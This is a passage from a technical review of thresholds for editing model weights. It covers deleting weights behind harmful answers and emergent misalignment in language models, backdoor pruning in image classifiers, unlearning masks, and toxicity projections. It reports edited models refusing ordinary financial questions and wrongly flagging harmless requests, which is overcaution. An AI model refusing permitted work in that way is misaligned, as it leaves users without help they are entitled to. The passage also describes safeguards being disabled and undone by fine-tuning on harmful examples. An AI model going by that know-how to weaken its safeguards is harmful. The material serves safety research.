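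An automatic classifier scored the answers for harm, from 0 for a refusal or harmless reply to 1 for a specific and fully compliant one. Because a model that only refuses more would also score low, Orgad and colleagues tested the edited models with refusals bypassed. A harsher test also disabled refusals inside the model. On requests from the collection that supplied the target set, the edit lowered the harm score in the milder test from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to almost zero in Qwen-14B. On a separate collection of requests, edited Llama scored 0.35 in the harsher test, about half the original model's 0.67.

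Deleting the weights modestly reduced general ability. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen-14B, and the average score on a set of reasoning tests fell by four or five points. When the researchers targeted factual knowledge instead of harmful answers, trivia accuracy and harmful output declined together. So the method can't separate some abilities from the rest of the model.

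The selected weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Orgad and colleagues repeated the selection with requests from a single category, such as malware, and removed any requests that also belonged to the category they would test. Deleting these weights substantially reduced harmful answers in the other categories. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with weights selected for trivia.

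Two controls test the ranking. The first, a random edit matched in the same way as the one in the sycophancy study, left both harm and general ability essentially unchanged. Like the sycophancy control, it copies the real edit's allocation, so it can't test that allocation.

The second control keeps the selected weights and deletes the next group in the ranking. In Llama, deleting the next group reduced harmful output nearly as much but hurt instruction following more. In the Qwen models, it was much less effective and less damaging. A layer quota moves deletions from one layer to another, so it will often replace a top-ranked weight with a lower-ranked one. These results suggest that the amount this substitution worsens the edit varies a good deal between models.

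### What safety training changes

The separation between harmful output and other abilities depends on how developers trained the model. In the milder test, with at most five points of trivia accuracy lost, deletion could reduce harm by 92% in the instruction-trained version of Llama and by 48% in the base version. Published checkpoints from each stage of training show when the change appears in OLMo-3-7B, an open model. With refusals disabled and up to ten points of accuracy lost, the largest reduction in harm was 39% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and 94% after the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer some answers over others. Orgad and colleagues caution that it would take a controlled experiment to establish whether preference training itself is the cause. Model size also matters. They could not separate harmful output from other abilities in a Qwen model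 with 1.5 billion weights, and the separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

Orgad and colleagues tested a later version of Mistral-7B, the model used in the search, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training. When deletion could lower accuracy by up to ten points, it reduced harm by 90% in the milder test, and the refusal rate rose from 40% to 82%. With refusals disabled, the largest reduction in harm within the same accuracy limit was 40%. The 1.17% rate of unsafe answers that Si and colleagues achieved may also depend largely on refusals, since those increased greatly in their model too. A comparison of thresholds that counts only unsafe answers could therefore favor whichever edit causes more refusals.

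### Side effects near the target

General benchmarks also failed to detect how the edit changed responses to harmless questions on topics close to the target. To test for this, Orgad and colleagues built a set of ordinary questions about money, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests. The edit raised Llama's refusal rate on these questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The edited Qwen models still answered, but the 14-billion-weight version began with an apology 73.0% of the time and the larger one 45.9%, up from zero in both.

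The edited models could still recognize and explain harm, with some loss. When asked why a request was harmful, the edited Llama and Qwen-14B refused nearly every time. Once the researchers bypassed the refusals, Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6, and Qwen's scored 3.9, down from 5.0. The models also became worse at judging harmless requests, particularly Llama, which called 32% of them harmful, up from 2% before the edit.

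The preservation set probably contributed to this. Filtering out safety-related instructions avoided protecting the weights that produce harmful answers, but it also left harmless requests on sensitive subjects unprotected. Switching between a global and a layerwise threshold wouldn't fix this, because both would rank weights by the same incomplete preservation score.

### Further training after the deletion

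Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much, but not all, of the edited models' lost ability. A language model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median was 9 for the unedited models after the same fine-tuning, and the edited models scored lower. Some of the edited models' answers had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful reply but left out the details that would make it usable. The ordinary harm classifier often scored such answers only modestly below those of the unedited models, so its scores can overstate the recovery.

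Harmless training can also weaken safeguards. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned edited and unedited models on the same ordinary instructions, then asked them harmful questions directly. The edited models had lower harm scores, but the gap varied widely: 0.036 against 0.300 in Llama, 0.083 against 0.204 in Qwen-14B, and 0.153 against 0.224 in Qwen-32B.

Deleting weights before training can also limit what the training does. Fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues studied it with bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. In each area, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 other prompts. They used those answers to select weights, deleted those weights from the original model, and then trained it on the same 5,000 examples.

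The edited models learned the narrow bad advice as well as unedited ones did but gave fewer misaligned answers outside that area. This often held even when the deletion and the training used different areas. Deleting random weights had no such effect, and deleting the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, so harmful answers and this broader misalignment appear to depend on different weights. In one case, deleting weights selected with the extreme sports data considerably reduced Qwen-14B's coding ability.

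### An unstated comparison group

Orgad and colleagues define the target set as the top fraction of weights by score, but they do not state whether they take that fraction within each matrix or across the whole model.

The random control doesn't show whether the original edit targeted an equal share of the weights in each matrix. It records how many weights the edit deleted from each matrix, but those counts would vary even if the targeted shares were equal, because protection spares more weights in some matrices than in others. Shapira and colleagues rank target scores within each matrix in their adaptation, but that is little evidence of how the original ranked them.

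The two readings imply quite different edits. In Llama, a cutoff per matrix would make about 2,350 weights in each MLP matrix candidates for deletion, and about 8,700 in each layer. A global cutoff could take most of its roughly 280,000 candidates from a few layers and none from others. This difference affects how to interpret the paper's most informative experiment about depth.

### The layer-range test

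The researchers take the weights selected for the full edit and delete only those in one continuous range of layers. They use the harsher test, with refusals disabled, and count a range as sufficient if its harm score comes within 0.05 of the full edit's. They first try each half of the model. If neither half is sufficient, they slide a window half the model's length through every position. If some position works, they then slide a quarter-length window through that range.

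The table gives harm scores, with layers numbered from 0. Lower scores mean that the deletion removed more of the behavior.

| Layers edited | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| First half | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Second half | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Best half-length window | 0.32 (layers 2–17) | 0.36 (layers 15–38) | 0.62 (layers 32–63) |
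| Best quarter-length window | 0.61 (layers 6–13) | not tested | not tested |

In Llama, deleting the selected weights in layers 2 to 17 worked as well as deleting them in all 32 layers. Editing only the first half of the layers left the harm score just above the limit of 0.40, while editing only the second half left it at 0.67, the same as in the unedited model. No edit to a window of eight layers came close to the full effect.

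Deleting the selected weights within a single window of half the layers was not enough in either Qwen model. In Qwen-14B, deleting them in either half alone left the model about as harmful as the unedited model had been on the other collection of requests, where it scored 0.64. Deleting them in both halves lowered the score to 0.13. Refusal, by contrast, depends on a narrow band of layers in all three models.

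Editing two ranges of layers together can lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In Llama, the successful window consists of layers 2 to 9 and layers 10 to 17. No eight-layer window scored below 0.61, so editing either range alone could lower the score by at most 0.06, for a total of 0.12. Editing both lowered it by 0.35, about three times as much. The extra effect is even larger in Qwen-14B, where anyone who ranked layers by editing one range at a time would conclude that neither half of the model mattered.

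### What this means for a concentrated edit

Limiting the edit to a shorter range of layers also reduces the number of deletions, so the test doesn't show that a global threshold must fail here if it puts most deletions in a few layers. If deletions were split equally among all matrices, an eight-layer window in Llama would contain only about a quarter of them. To test concentration itself, an editor would have to make as many deletions inside the window as in the full edit, by also deleting lower-ranked weights from those layers.

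Orgad and colleagues don't state whether they ranked weights across the whole model or within each matrix, which adds to the uncertainty. If they ranked across the whole model, the need for a broad range of layers is good evidence that harmful output depends on many layers, because the ranking could have selected weights from only a few. If they ranked within each matrix, the ranking rule itself spread the edit over all depths. The test would still show that deleting the selected weights in a short range of layers is not enough, but deleting other weights in that range might be.

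The combined effect could also occur if the layers' contributions are additive. Suppose one layer adds 6 to some quantity in the residual stream, a later layer adds 5, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever the total exceeds 4. Removing just one contribution leaves the total above 4, so stopping the harmful answer requires removing both. A global threshold would still be the best way to lower the total with a given number of deletions, and a short window would fail because it doesn't lower the total enough.

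Alternatively, the later layer may add its 5 only when the earlier contribution is missing. The later weights would then have low scores in the intact model, and a global threshold would miss them. Deleting an equal share of each layer would remove some later weights, but might well choose the wrong ones. Recomputing the scores after the first deletions would reveal the model's new dependence on the later weights. This supports editing in rounds, as Si and colleagues do, whichever comparison group the editor uses. The layer-range results fit both explanations.

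The search on Mistral-7B cut only two types of matrix, but that doesn't contradict a broad dependence on depth. Each layer has one attention output matrix, so if the 18 cuts to these matrices were all to different ones, they covered 18 of the 32 layers.

A third study shows that a ranking across the whole network can at least move behavior in the intended direction. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) scored all 2,088,960 rows of the attention and MLP matrices in Qwen3-14B against a written description of a model that keeps to safety boundaries, using gradients from a second model they had trained to describe weight changes. They kept the 50,000 rows with the strongest gradients specific to that description. From these, they deleted the 10,445 rows whose weights, multiplied by their gradients and summed, gave the most negative totals. By a first-order estimate, these deletions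 should make the description less likely. But refusals of harmful prompts rose from 57.9% to 64.1%, with almost no garbled text, so the estimate doesn't explain why the edit worked.

That is a small gain from deleting 0.5% of the rows, a far larger share of the network than B-TAP removes. Chen, Lin and Shao compared their selection with selections based on other scores at the same number of rows, but not with a layerwise version of their method. They also didn't measure how the edited model treats harmless prompts, so part of the gain could be the same over-refusal that appeared in Mistral and Llama.

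## Thresholds in backdoor removal and machine unlearning

Orgad and colleagues did not state their comparison group, but thresholds in backdoor removal and machine unlearning are usually explicit. Most of the experiments in these fields use image classifiers. Another important difference is that most unlearning methods continue training the weights they select instead of deleting them.

### Scoring the channels behind a backdoor

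*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a yellow sticker on it. The classifier handles ordinary images correctly, so normal testing doesn't reveal the problem. Attackers plant backdoors by tampering with training, and nearly half the respondents in an industry survey the paper cites used weights from third parties.

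Zheng and colleagues' outlier rule is part of a method called channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP). It looks for channels that can react strongly because a small trigger could not otherwise flip the output. The score is an upper bound on that reaction, computed from the weights alone. For channel k of layer l, the bound is

$$\lVert w_{l,k}\rVert\prod_{i<l}\sigma(W_i),$$

where the first factor is the most that the channel's own weights can amplify their input, and σ(W_i) is the most that an earlier layer i can amplify its input.

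The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so it does not affect how channels rank within the layer, and CLP never has to compute it. A global threshold on the full bound would require computing it. The product is also a worst case, in which every earlier layer amplifies the signal as much as possible, and this becomes less realistic with depth. A separate cutoff for each layer, at the mean plus u standard deviations, avoids both problems.

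To check the score, Zheng and colleagues trained a backdoored ResNet-18, a common image network, and measured how much each channel's activation changed when they added the trigger. The change correlated strongly with the score, and some layers had a few channels that were extreme outliers on both measures. CLP needs no images and ran in 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, learns a mask value for each neuron from a small set of clean images. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) describes ANP as using these masks to perturb the neurons' weights and then removing the most sensitive neurons. Those neurons end up with low mask values, and ANP selects them with a single cutoff shared by all neurons.

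ANP measures how much the network's output changes when a channel is disturbed, while CLP measures how much a channel can change when the input does. By the earlier argument about units, ANP's score is a better candidate for a global threshold because it is tied to the final output. CLP's score leaves out everything that later layers do with the channel, so it provides little basis for comparing channels at different depths.

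### How well the two defenses work

Zheng and colleagues ran both methods against seven attacks on each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200. ANP used 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives averages in percent. Attack success is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet, attack success |
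|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03 | 98.72 | 63.43 | 97.47 |
| ANP | 92.54 | 18.23 | 60.91 | 17.62 |
| CLP | 93.36 | 2.81 | 62.39 | 1.89 |

ANP does worse than CLP mostly because of one attack on each dataset. With ANP, an attack that shifts every label by one still succeeded 86% of the time on CIFAR-10, and one that warps the image slightly still succeeded 87% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. Without those two attacks, ANP's average attack success rates are 6.9% and 6.1%, against 3.1% and 1.9% for CLP. The CIFAR-10 figures also need some caution because ANP and an unrelated defense have identical results to two decimal places for three of the seven attacks, which looks like a copying error.

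These results also come from CLP's own inventors. Li and colleagues, who propose a rival method, write that CLP and ANP can push attack success below 1%, but often with a loss of more than two points of clean accuracy and with settings that need tuning for each attack. Dunnett and colleagues, whose survey covers both methods, benchmarked 16 defenses in 122,236 experiments. Performance varied considerably with the setting, and most newer defenses did not substantially improve on two early ones.

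This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because CLP and ANP also differ in their scores and data. A cleaner test would apply a single global cutoff to CLP's scores, or layerwise cutoffs to ANP's masks.

### When the outlier rule misses a backdoor

CLP has only one setting, u, and the range of values that work depends on the attack. Against an attack that blends a faint image into the input, any u from 3 to 5 worked about equally well. The range was much narrower for an attack that leaves the training labels correct. The best value also depends on the network. For VGG-16 it was about 9, which did not work on the other networks, although 3 to 4 was generally a reasonable choice.

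Near u = 0, the rule removes every channel above its layer's mean. Attack success then rose back to 100% in some cases, presumably because the damaged network assigned the attacker's label to every input. Zheng and colleagues consider ANP harder to tune because it needs careful adjustment for each attack.

As the two-layer example showed, the outlier rule can also miss a layer in which many parts are involved. Its formula gives the limit. Suppose a share f of a layer's channels all score d above the rest, and the rest all score the same. The layer's mean is then fd above the ordinary score, and its standard deviation is d√(f(1 − f)). The raised channels exceed the mean by

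$$\frac{d-fd}{d\sqrt{f(1-f)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

standard deviations. The size of the gap, d, cancels. With u = 3, the rule flags these channels only if they make up less than 10% of the layer, and with u = 5 only if they make up less than 3.8%. In a layer of 512 channels, the widest in ResNet-18, CLP would remove 51 equally raised channels at u = 3. If there were 52, it would remove none of them, however sensitive they were.

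Real scores vary more than this, but an attacker who knew the rule could still try to hide a backdoor by spreading it over many channels. A global threshold on comparable scores would not fail this way, because a heavily affected layer would lose more channels.

Li and colleagues found that some neurons in a backdoored ResNet-18 mattered both to the backdoor and to clean accuracy, so no cutoff could separate the two completely. They also found that the trigger activated almost the same channel numbers in the last two residual blocks, because residual connections link those channels. A rule that treats each layer alone ignores this link. Their method removes a linked channel from the whole group of layers at once, and they recommend using it only on deeper layers.

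### SalUn's mask over half the network

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. Retraining without the data does this exactly but takes a lot of compute, so researchers judge less compute-intensive methods by how closely the resulting model matches a retrained one.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, select weights by the gradient of the loss on the data to forget. The mask includes weight i if

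$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{forget}}}{\partial w_i}\right|\ge\gamma .$$

SalUn usually sets its threshold γ to the median over the whole network, so the threshold is global and selects half of all weights. It then trains those weights and freezes the others. During this training, the images to forget have random wrong labels, while the remaining images keep their correct ones.

SalUn scores each weight by its gradient alone, without the weight's value, so the score depends on the network's scale, as magnitudes do. Using only the gradient is easier to defend here than it would be for deletion, because SalUn moves weights along a gradient, and a weight with a small gradient would hardly move anyway.

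In a test of forgetting a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, SalUn differed from a retrained network by an average of 1.15 percentage points over four measures, compared with 7.15 for random-label training without the mask. Nearly all of that improvement came from membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an image was in the training data. The difference on that measure was 24.5 points for random-label training and 1.5 for SalUn. The two methods were close on the other three measures, which are accuracies.

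### Comparing a weight with itself

Selective Synaptic Dampening, by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), uses a ratio instead. A weight's importance I_i is its average squared gradient over a set of examples. The method shrinks the weight if

$$\frac{I_i^{\text{forget}}}{I_i^{\text{all}}}>\alpha ,$$

and shrinks it more the larger the ratio is. It doesn't rank weights against each other at all. The cutoff α is the same everywhere, though, so this is a global threshold on the ratio, and the number of edits in each layer is open.

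Rescaling a matrix by c divides both importances by c², so differences in units between layers cancel in their ratio, as they did in the earlier ratios. A layer that is ten times as important as another for the forgotten data gets no priority if it is also ten times as important for everything else.

The ratio also has a ceiling. If the data to forget make up a fraction f of the training data, they contribute at least f times their own importance to the overall average, so

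$$I_i^{\text{all}}\ge f\,I_i^{\text{forget}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I_i^{\text{forget}}}{I_i^{\text{all}}}\le\frac{1}{f}.$$

When half the data is to be forgotten, no ratio can exceed 2, so any α above 2 leaves the network unchanged. If that half is also a random sample, most ratios should be close to 1 in every layer. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the method to forget a random half of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the forgotten half stayed at 99.99%, compared with 91.07% for a retrained network. The limit on the ratios may explain why accuracy stayed so high, though poorly chosen settings could have had the same effect.

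### Where a global mask falls

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) reports how many weights SalUn's mask selects at each depth of a ResNet-18. The network has an input layer, four stages of several layers each, and an output layer. The table gives the paper's averages for forgetting one class of CIFAR-10. The share of all weights can be calculated from the other two columns.

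| Part of the network | Share of all weights (%) | Share of the mask (%) | Selected within the part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 92.1 |
| Stage 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 67.5 |
| Stage 2 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 64.7 |
| Stage 3 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 54.7 |
| Stage 4 | 75.1 | 71.5 | 47.6 |
| Output layer | 0.05 | 0.09 | 99.2 |

The global cutoff selects a larger share of the network's small parts than of its large ones. The conservation law predicts the same pattern in simpler networks, although it concerns a different score. A layerwise threshold with equal shares would select 50% of every part, which would put 75.1% of the mask in stage 4, compared with 71.5% under the global cutoff. When the mask covers half the network, the two kinds of threshold distribute the edit almost identically. They could still differ greatly for a small edit, where only the highest gradients are selected.

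### A random mask does as well

Habbati and colleagues then tested whether it matters which weights the mask selects. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, and made them forget one class at a time. They compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. All three conditions used the same starting network, random-label training, learning rate and number of passes over the data. They repeated the comparison for ten classes in each dataset, with three random seeds per class.

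In all three versions, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero. To test whether the class was still recognizable inside the network, the researchers averaged the internal features of five images from it, then checked whether other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. The table gives the percentage of images recovered this way.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
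|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the class remained about as recoverable with SalUn's mask as with a random one, and far more recoverable than in a retrained network. A statistical test confirmed that the three edited networks differed by less than five points. The measure is not very informative on CIFAR-100, because even the retrained network scored no better than the edited ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal features, also showed no meaningful difference between the masks on either dataset. Selecting as few as 10% or as many as 70% of the weights did not give SalUn a consistent advantage, though that check covered only three classes.

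SalUn's masks depend little on which class is being unlearned. The masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes had an overlap of 0.397. Identical masks would score 1, and random masks would score 0.333. A mask computed from the data to keep overlapped with them almost as much, at 0.395.

The experiment also indirectly tests how allocation across layers affects recovery. A random mask selects about half the weights in every layer, as an equal-share threshold would. Replacing SalUn's global cutoff with a random mask changed both the allocation and the choice of weights, but made no difference to recovery on CIFAR-10. The two allocations were already similar, so this result doesn't show how much allocation matters when an edit is more concentrated.

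In the studies of sycophancy and harmful output, by contrast, deleting random weights had almost no effect, so the choice of weights mattered. Those edits were very small and were not followed by training. SalUn trains millions of weights, and training can evidently suppress a class by changing almost any large selection of them.

### Late layers and early layers

Habbati and colleagues attribute their result to where the gradients are. Before any masking, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 is in stages 3 and 4 and the output layer, so every mask acts mainly on late layers. But these layers also contain 94% of the weights, so the gradient is spread roughly in proportion to the number of weights. On CIFAR-100, the same layers have only 81% of the squared gradient, which is less than their share of the weights.

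Their next experiment is more informative because it changes which layers are edited. They froze stage 4 and the output layer and trained only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so changing the output did not require editing the late layers. But on CIFAR-100, the five-image method recovered the class 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% under SalUn's mask and 67.9% before unlearning.

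Two edits with nearly the same effect on the output can leave different traces inside the network, depending on their depth. However, the linear probe still recognized the class about 92% of the time in both cases. Editing the late layers moved the class within the network's features without erasing it. The early edit could also change only half as many weights, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

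These tests covered only the forgetting of whole classes in one small image network. They did not cover image generation, where Fan and colleagues had found that the mask does matter. When they used a random mask to make an image generator forget airplanes, it produced noisy pictures for that class and worse pictures of some other classes. SalUn's mask caused neither problem. Their evidence is a set of sample images, with one forgotten class.

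### Spectral and retention-based masks

A better mask might still succeed where SalUn's did not. Bai and colleagues select directions instead of single weights. At each training step, they split each matrix's gradient into independent directions, rank them by strength, and keep the top 70%. The threshold is therefore layerwise, with the same share of directions kept in every matrix.

They threshold the sum of a forgetting gradient and a retaining gradient. If both gradients are large along some direction but their sum is small, they roughly oppose each other, so a step that helps one goal hurts the other. Dropping directions where the sum is small therefore avoids some side effects. Bai and colleagues extend this argument to masks over single weights and present it as support for SalUn. But SalUn's mask uses only the forgetting gradient, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly.

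Adding the spectral method to SalUn reduced its average gap with a retrained network from 1.21 to 1.10 points when forgetting a tenth of CIFAR-10, and from 3.91 to 3.21 points when forgetting half. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap fell from 7.40 to 5.35 points because better forgetting outweighed a drop in accuracy on new images from 53.3% to 51.3%, compared with 59.9% for the retrained network. In the language model Llama-2-7B, the method improved a combined score for forgetting and usefulness in five of six comparisons.

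The exact cutoff mattered little. Keeping anywhere from 50% to 90% of the directions gave average differences of 1.10 to 1.23 points on CIFAR-10, which is within the variation between runs. Keeping only 10% raised the average difference to 1.86 points.

In *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead build the mask from the data to keep. They freeze weights with large gradients on those data and train the rest, much as a preservation set protects weights from deletion. When forgetting random images, this method had an average difference from a retrained network of 0.88 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.39 for SalUn, and 6.80 on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.91. When forgetting whole classes, as Habbati and colleagues did, the improvements over SalUn were only 0.08 and 0.16 points.

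Both papers measured accuracy and membership inference, not whether the forgotten data remained recognizable in the network's internal features, so their gains don't contradict the random-mask result. Ding and colleagues' retention-based mask may even support it, because their method and SalUn train largely different weights and still end up with nearly the same scores. If both masks cover half the network, the overlap of 0.395 means that Ding and colleagues' rule would freeze about 57% of the weights SalUn would train for a CIFAR-10 class.

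## Thresholds in projection and model editing

Bai and colleagues' spectral mask selected directions in a gradient instead of individual weights. Model editing can also remove directions from the weights themselves. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in a vector, and many researchers think models represent traits such as toxicity along a few directions. Removing one usually changes every weight in a matrix, so it is no longer useful to limit how many weights change. Thresholds instead determine how many directions to remove from each layer, which layers to edit, or how much of an earlier change to keep.

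### The projection formula

Let v be a vector of length 1 in the space of a matrix's outputs. The part of W that writes along v is vvᵀW, and a projection edit subtracts it:

$$W' = W - vv^\top W = (I-vv^\top)W ,$$

where I is the identity matrix. To remove k directions at right angles to one another, replace vvᵀ with P, the sum of vvᵀ over all of them.

For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8),

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.8\\1.6&2.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

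For any input (x₁, x₂), the edited matrix outputs (x₁ − x₂) times the vector (0.8, −0.6). This vector is at a right angle to v, so the output never has a component along v.

The Frobenius norm of the edit is the length of vᵀW, here √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. It depends on how strongly the matrix wrote along v, so removing the same direction from two layers can be a large edit in one and a tiny edit in the other. The edit changes only this matrix, so unedited layers can still write along v into the residual stream. Some run-time interventions avoid this by projecting v out of the stream itself.

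### A cutoff or a fixed rank

An editor can find the directions by taking pairs of examples with and without the behavior, subtracting one example's internal vector from the other's, and stacking the differences into a matrix for each layer. A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how large the differences are along it. The table compares three ways of choosing among four directions in each of two layers.

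| Rule | Layer A: 9, 5, 4, 1 | Layer B: 3, 2.5, 2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rank of two | 9, 5 | 3, 2.5 |
| Global cutoff at 3.5 | 9, 5, 4 | none |
| At least half the layer's largest value | 9, 5 | 3, 2.5, 2 |

The fixed rank removes two directions from each layer, as a layerwise threshold with equal shares would. The global cutoff removes three from layer A and none from layer B. The relative cutoff removes more from layer B, because it depends only on how quickly a layer's values fall off, not on their overall size.

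Singular values are hard to compare between layers. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, which inflates the values in late layers even if the behavior makes up the same proportion of the stream. Singular values also grow with the number of pairs, roughly doubling when it quadruples, so a cutoff chosen on a small sample removes more directions when applied to a large one. A fixed rank avoids both problems, but it removes directions even from layers where none is strongly related to the behavior.

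### Toxicity directions

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, used a fixed rank to make language models less toxic. Their method, ProFS, takes pairs of toxic and ordinary sentences, finds the top k directions in each layer, and projects them out of the layer's second MLP matrix. It edits every layer from a chosen starting point upward. They set k to 2 for GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, and to 10 for four models with 6 to 7 billion weights.

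They also estimated a separate rank for each layer with a statistical procedure, which usually gave 2 or 3 and occasionally 4 or 5. They used these estimates only as a starting point for choosing a single k. Since the estimates varied so little, using a different rank for each layer would probably have changed the edit less than changing the range of layers did.

The table gives their results for different ranges of layers in GPT-2. Toxicity is an automatic classifier's rating of the model's continuations of provocative prompts. The edit removes two directions per layer, so the number of directions is twice the number of layers edited.

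| Layers edited | Directions removed | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 20 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 22 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 22 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 20 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 48 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

This is one of the few comparisons that vary which layers are edited while keeping the number of removed directions nearly equal. Removing 20 directions from the last ten layers cut toxicity by almost half. Removing 20 from the first ten layers made the model much more toxic and worse at predicting text. Editing all 24 layers, including the last ten, left toxicity about where it started and raised perplexity the most. Removing the same number of directions from every layer would therefore have been a bad choice here.

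The range of layers with the lowest toxicity after editing is not clearly the best choice, because editing layers 10 to 20 achieved three-quarters of that range's reduction in toxicity with a quarter of its rise in perplexity. The paper's main text gives layer 11 as the starting point for GPT-2, but its headline results match the edit to layers 15 to 24. In the four larger models, average accuracy on seven tasks changed by less than 0.7 points.

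Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 11 to 24 one at a time and added up the changes in the probabilities of the most affected words. The totals were close to the changes from editing those layers together, so the layers' effects were nearly additive. In Orgad and colleagues' study, by contrast, editing two ranges of layers together affected harmful answers far more than the sum of their separate effects. The two studies used different measures, though, and a sum of changes in word probability may not predict how toxic a whole continuation is.

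A direction can have a high singular value without belonging to the behavior. In the raw differences, the strongest direction matched the average of the ordinary sentences, which mostly represents common words and punctuation. Leaving it in lowered toxicity to 9.9% but raised perplexity to 94.9, and the model wrote nonsense. ProFS therefore removes this direction from the differences before ranking the rest. Without that step, all three rules in the earlier table would select it first wherever they selected any direction.

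### Adding a direction to selected rows

*Model Surgery* (2024) changes selected rows of the gate matrices, which control how strongly each MLP neuron responds. It adds a multiple α of a probe p, a direction associated with the behavior, to each selected row r. For an input x, the signal to that neuron's gate becomes

$$(r+\alpha p)\cdot x = r\cdot x+\alpha\,(p\cdot x).$$

Every selected neuron receives the same extra signal, regardless of its original weights. The change to each selected row also has the same norm. If p has the same length in every layer, a layer with 30% of the selected rows therefore has 30% of the edit's squared norm, so these two common measures of a layer's share of the edit are equal.

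The choice of row score still affects which layers the edit changes. Ranking rows across the network by their dot product with p would favor layers whose rows have large norms. Ranking them by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, would remove that advantage.

### One similarity cutoff for the whole network

A projection can also undo part of an earlier change. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, wanted to keep fine-tuning from weakening a model's safeguards. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small added change ΔW for selected matrices. For each of these, Safe LoRA computes V, the weights of the safety-trained model minus those of its base model. It then compares ΔW with a projected version of itself, CΔW:

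$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},\qquad s=\frac{\langle \Delta W, C\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F}.$$

Safe LoRA computes s, the cosine of the angle between the weight update ΔW and its projection CΔW. If s is below a cutoff τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. ProFS removes the part of a matrix that lies along its chosen directions, whereas Safe LoRA keeps only the part along its own.

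The cutoff is global, so the number of projected matrices varies with the model and the training data. Multiplying ΔW or V by a constant doesn't change s, which makes the scores comparable between matrices in the same limited sense as z-scores. A tiny update can fall below the cutoff while a large and more consequential one stays just above it. Along a direction where V has singular value σ, C multiplies the update by σ²/‖V‖_F, so it changes the update's size as well as its direction and is not an exact projection.

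Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogs, with 100 harmful examples mixed in. A cutoff of 0.35 led to projections in seven "layers", about 11% of the total. They trained only the model's 64 query and value matrices, so each of these layers is a single matrix. Training raised the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1.06 to 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the projections lowered it to 1.30. Training also raised the score for summaries from 34% to 50.7%, and the projections lowered it only to 49.8%.

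Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projections in about 35% of its matrices, which the researchers attribute to its weaker safety training. Harmfulness fell from 1.65 to 1.27, and the summary score fell from 49.4% to 49.0%. Projecting more matrices generally reduced usefulness more.

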